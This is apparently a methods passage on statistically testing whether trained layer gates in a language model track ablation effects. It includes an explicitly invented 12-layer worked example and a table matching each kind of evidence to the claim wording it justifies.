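A rank correlation across layers has only as many data points as the model has layers. To differ from zero at the 5% level, it must exceed about 0.58 with 12 independent layers, or about 0.35 with 32. Even a correlation of 0.6 over 32 independent layers is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Neighbouring layers aren't independent, because they tend to have similar gates and similar ablation effects. A common approximation for the effective number of data points is

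$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $a$ is the correlation between the gates of neighbouring layers, and $b$ is the same for their ablation effects. If both are 0.7, 32 layers count as about 11, and the threshold rises from 0.35 to about 0.60. Twelve layers count as about four, and the threshold is about 0.95.

Another way to allow for this is to shift the whole list of gates along the layers, moving values that fall off one end to the other, and recalculate the correlation at each position. Shifting keeps most neighbouring gates together. The smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of layers, which is about 3% for 32 layers and 8% for 12, so this test can never reach the 5% level in a single 12-layer model.

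It is better to test several models, treating each model's correlation as one observation, than to train the gates more often or put a gate on each branch. Abbes and colleagues take a similar approach to ablation and fine-tuning. They average each model's correlations over tasks, then calculate bootstrap intervals by recomputing those averages on resampled data. More frequent training makes each gate more precise but doesn't add layers. A gate on each branch doubles the number of gates, but the two branches of a layer may be related.

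### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers train gates on a frozen 12-layer language model, using news text and a penalty that closes gates. Five seeds, two starting values and three penalty strengths give 30 runs. The researchers claim that low gates identify layers with small ablation effects.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
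| Average gate, 30 runs | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Gate in run 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Ablation effect | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The gates barely change between runs, except in layers 5 and 6. In 16 runs, layer 5 ends at 0.95 and layer 6 at 0.05, and in the other 14 the values are swapped. The averages for the two layers, 0.53 and 0.47, are therefore far from the values in any single run.

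The average gates have a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ablation effects, which is above the threshold of 0.58. Without the first and last layers, the correlation falls to 0.47, below the threshold of about 0.63 for ten independent layers. Most of the evidence for the claim therefore comes from the first and last layers, and one could have guessed without training any gates that those two matter.

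Next, the researchers remove three layers at a time from the original model. They always keep layers 1 and 12, because any random set containing layer 1 would do so much damage that almost any other choice would look good by comparison.

| Layers removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Lowest gates in run 1 (5, 8 and 10) | 0.21 |
| Lowest average gates (8, 10 and 11) | 0.31 |
| Smallest ablation effects (5, 6 and 10) | 0.98 |
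| Highest gates in run 1 (2, 4 and 6) | 0.55 |
| 19 random sets | 0.24 to 1.25 |

The low gates in run 1 pass the test, because removing those layers does less damage than removing any of the random sets. Averaging the gates before choosing which layers to remove gives a worse set, because it hides that the model can lose either layer 5 or layer 6. The high gates fail their test. Removing those layers does more damage than removing 15 of the random sets, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

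With the gates from run 1, zeroing layer 6 raises the loss by 0.88, compared with 0.04 in the original model. Layer 5 is already nearly closed in that run, so nothing can replace layer 6. Removing both layers from the original model raises the loss by 0.90, which confirms that they are redundant with each other.

The trained gates give a loss of 3.02, compared with 2.90 for the original model. Setting them all to their average gives 5.10, and the best of 20 shuffles gives 3.60, so it matters which layer has which gate. Removing layers 5, 8 and 10 still raises the loss by only 0.22 on unseen news text, but it raises the loss on computer code by 0.75, about the same as the median random set.

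The original claim partly failed because the gate ranking of the middle layers doesn't match their ablation effects. The researchers can still claim that gate training identified three layers that can be removed together from this model with little damage on news text. They can't call those layers unimportant in general, or conclude from layer 6's higher gate that it matters more than layer 7.

### What each kind of evidence allows us to say

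The claim should name the model, the data and what the researchers changed. Even the strongest evidence in the table would not justify the unqualified claim that "layer 9 is unimportant".

| Evidence | Wording that it permits |
|---|---|
| One training run | "Layer 9's gate ended at 0.12 in this run." |
| A low gate with every seed, starting value and penalty strength | "Gate training consistently turns layer 9 down on this text." |
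| A high gate when the penalty opens gates and a low one when it closes them, in every run | "At these penalty strengths, the prediction loss did not keep layer 9 open." |
| A small rise in loss when layer 9 alone is zeroed, on new text | "This model needs layer 9 very little for this kind of text while all its other layers are present." |
| A high rank correlation with ablation effects in several models, allowing for similar neighbours | "In these models, gates rank layers roughly by the effect of removing each one." |
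| Less damage from removing the low-gate layers together than from random sets, on new text | "Gate training found a set of layers that this model can lose together at this cost." |
| Little loss after training again without layer 9 | "A model of this design can learn to perform about as well without layer 9." |
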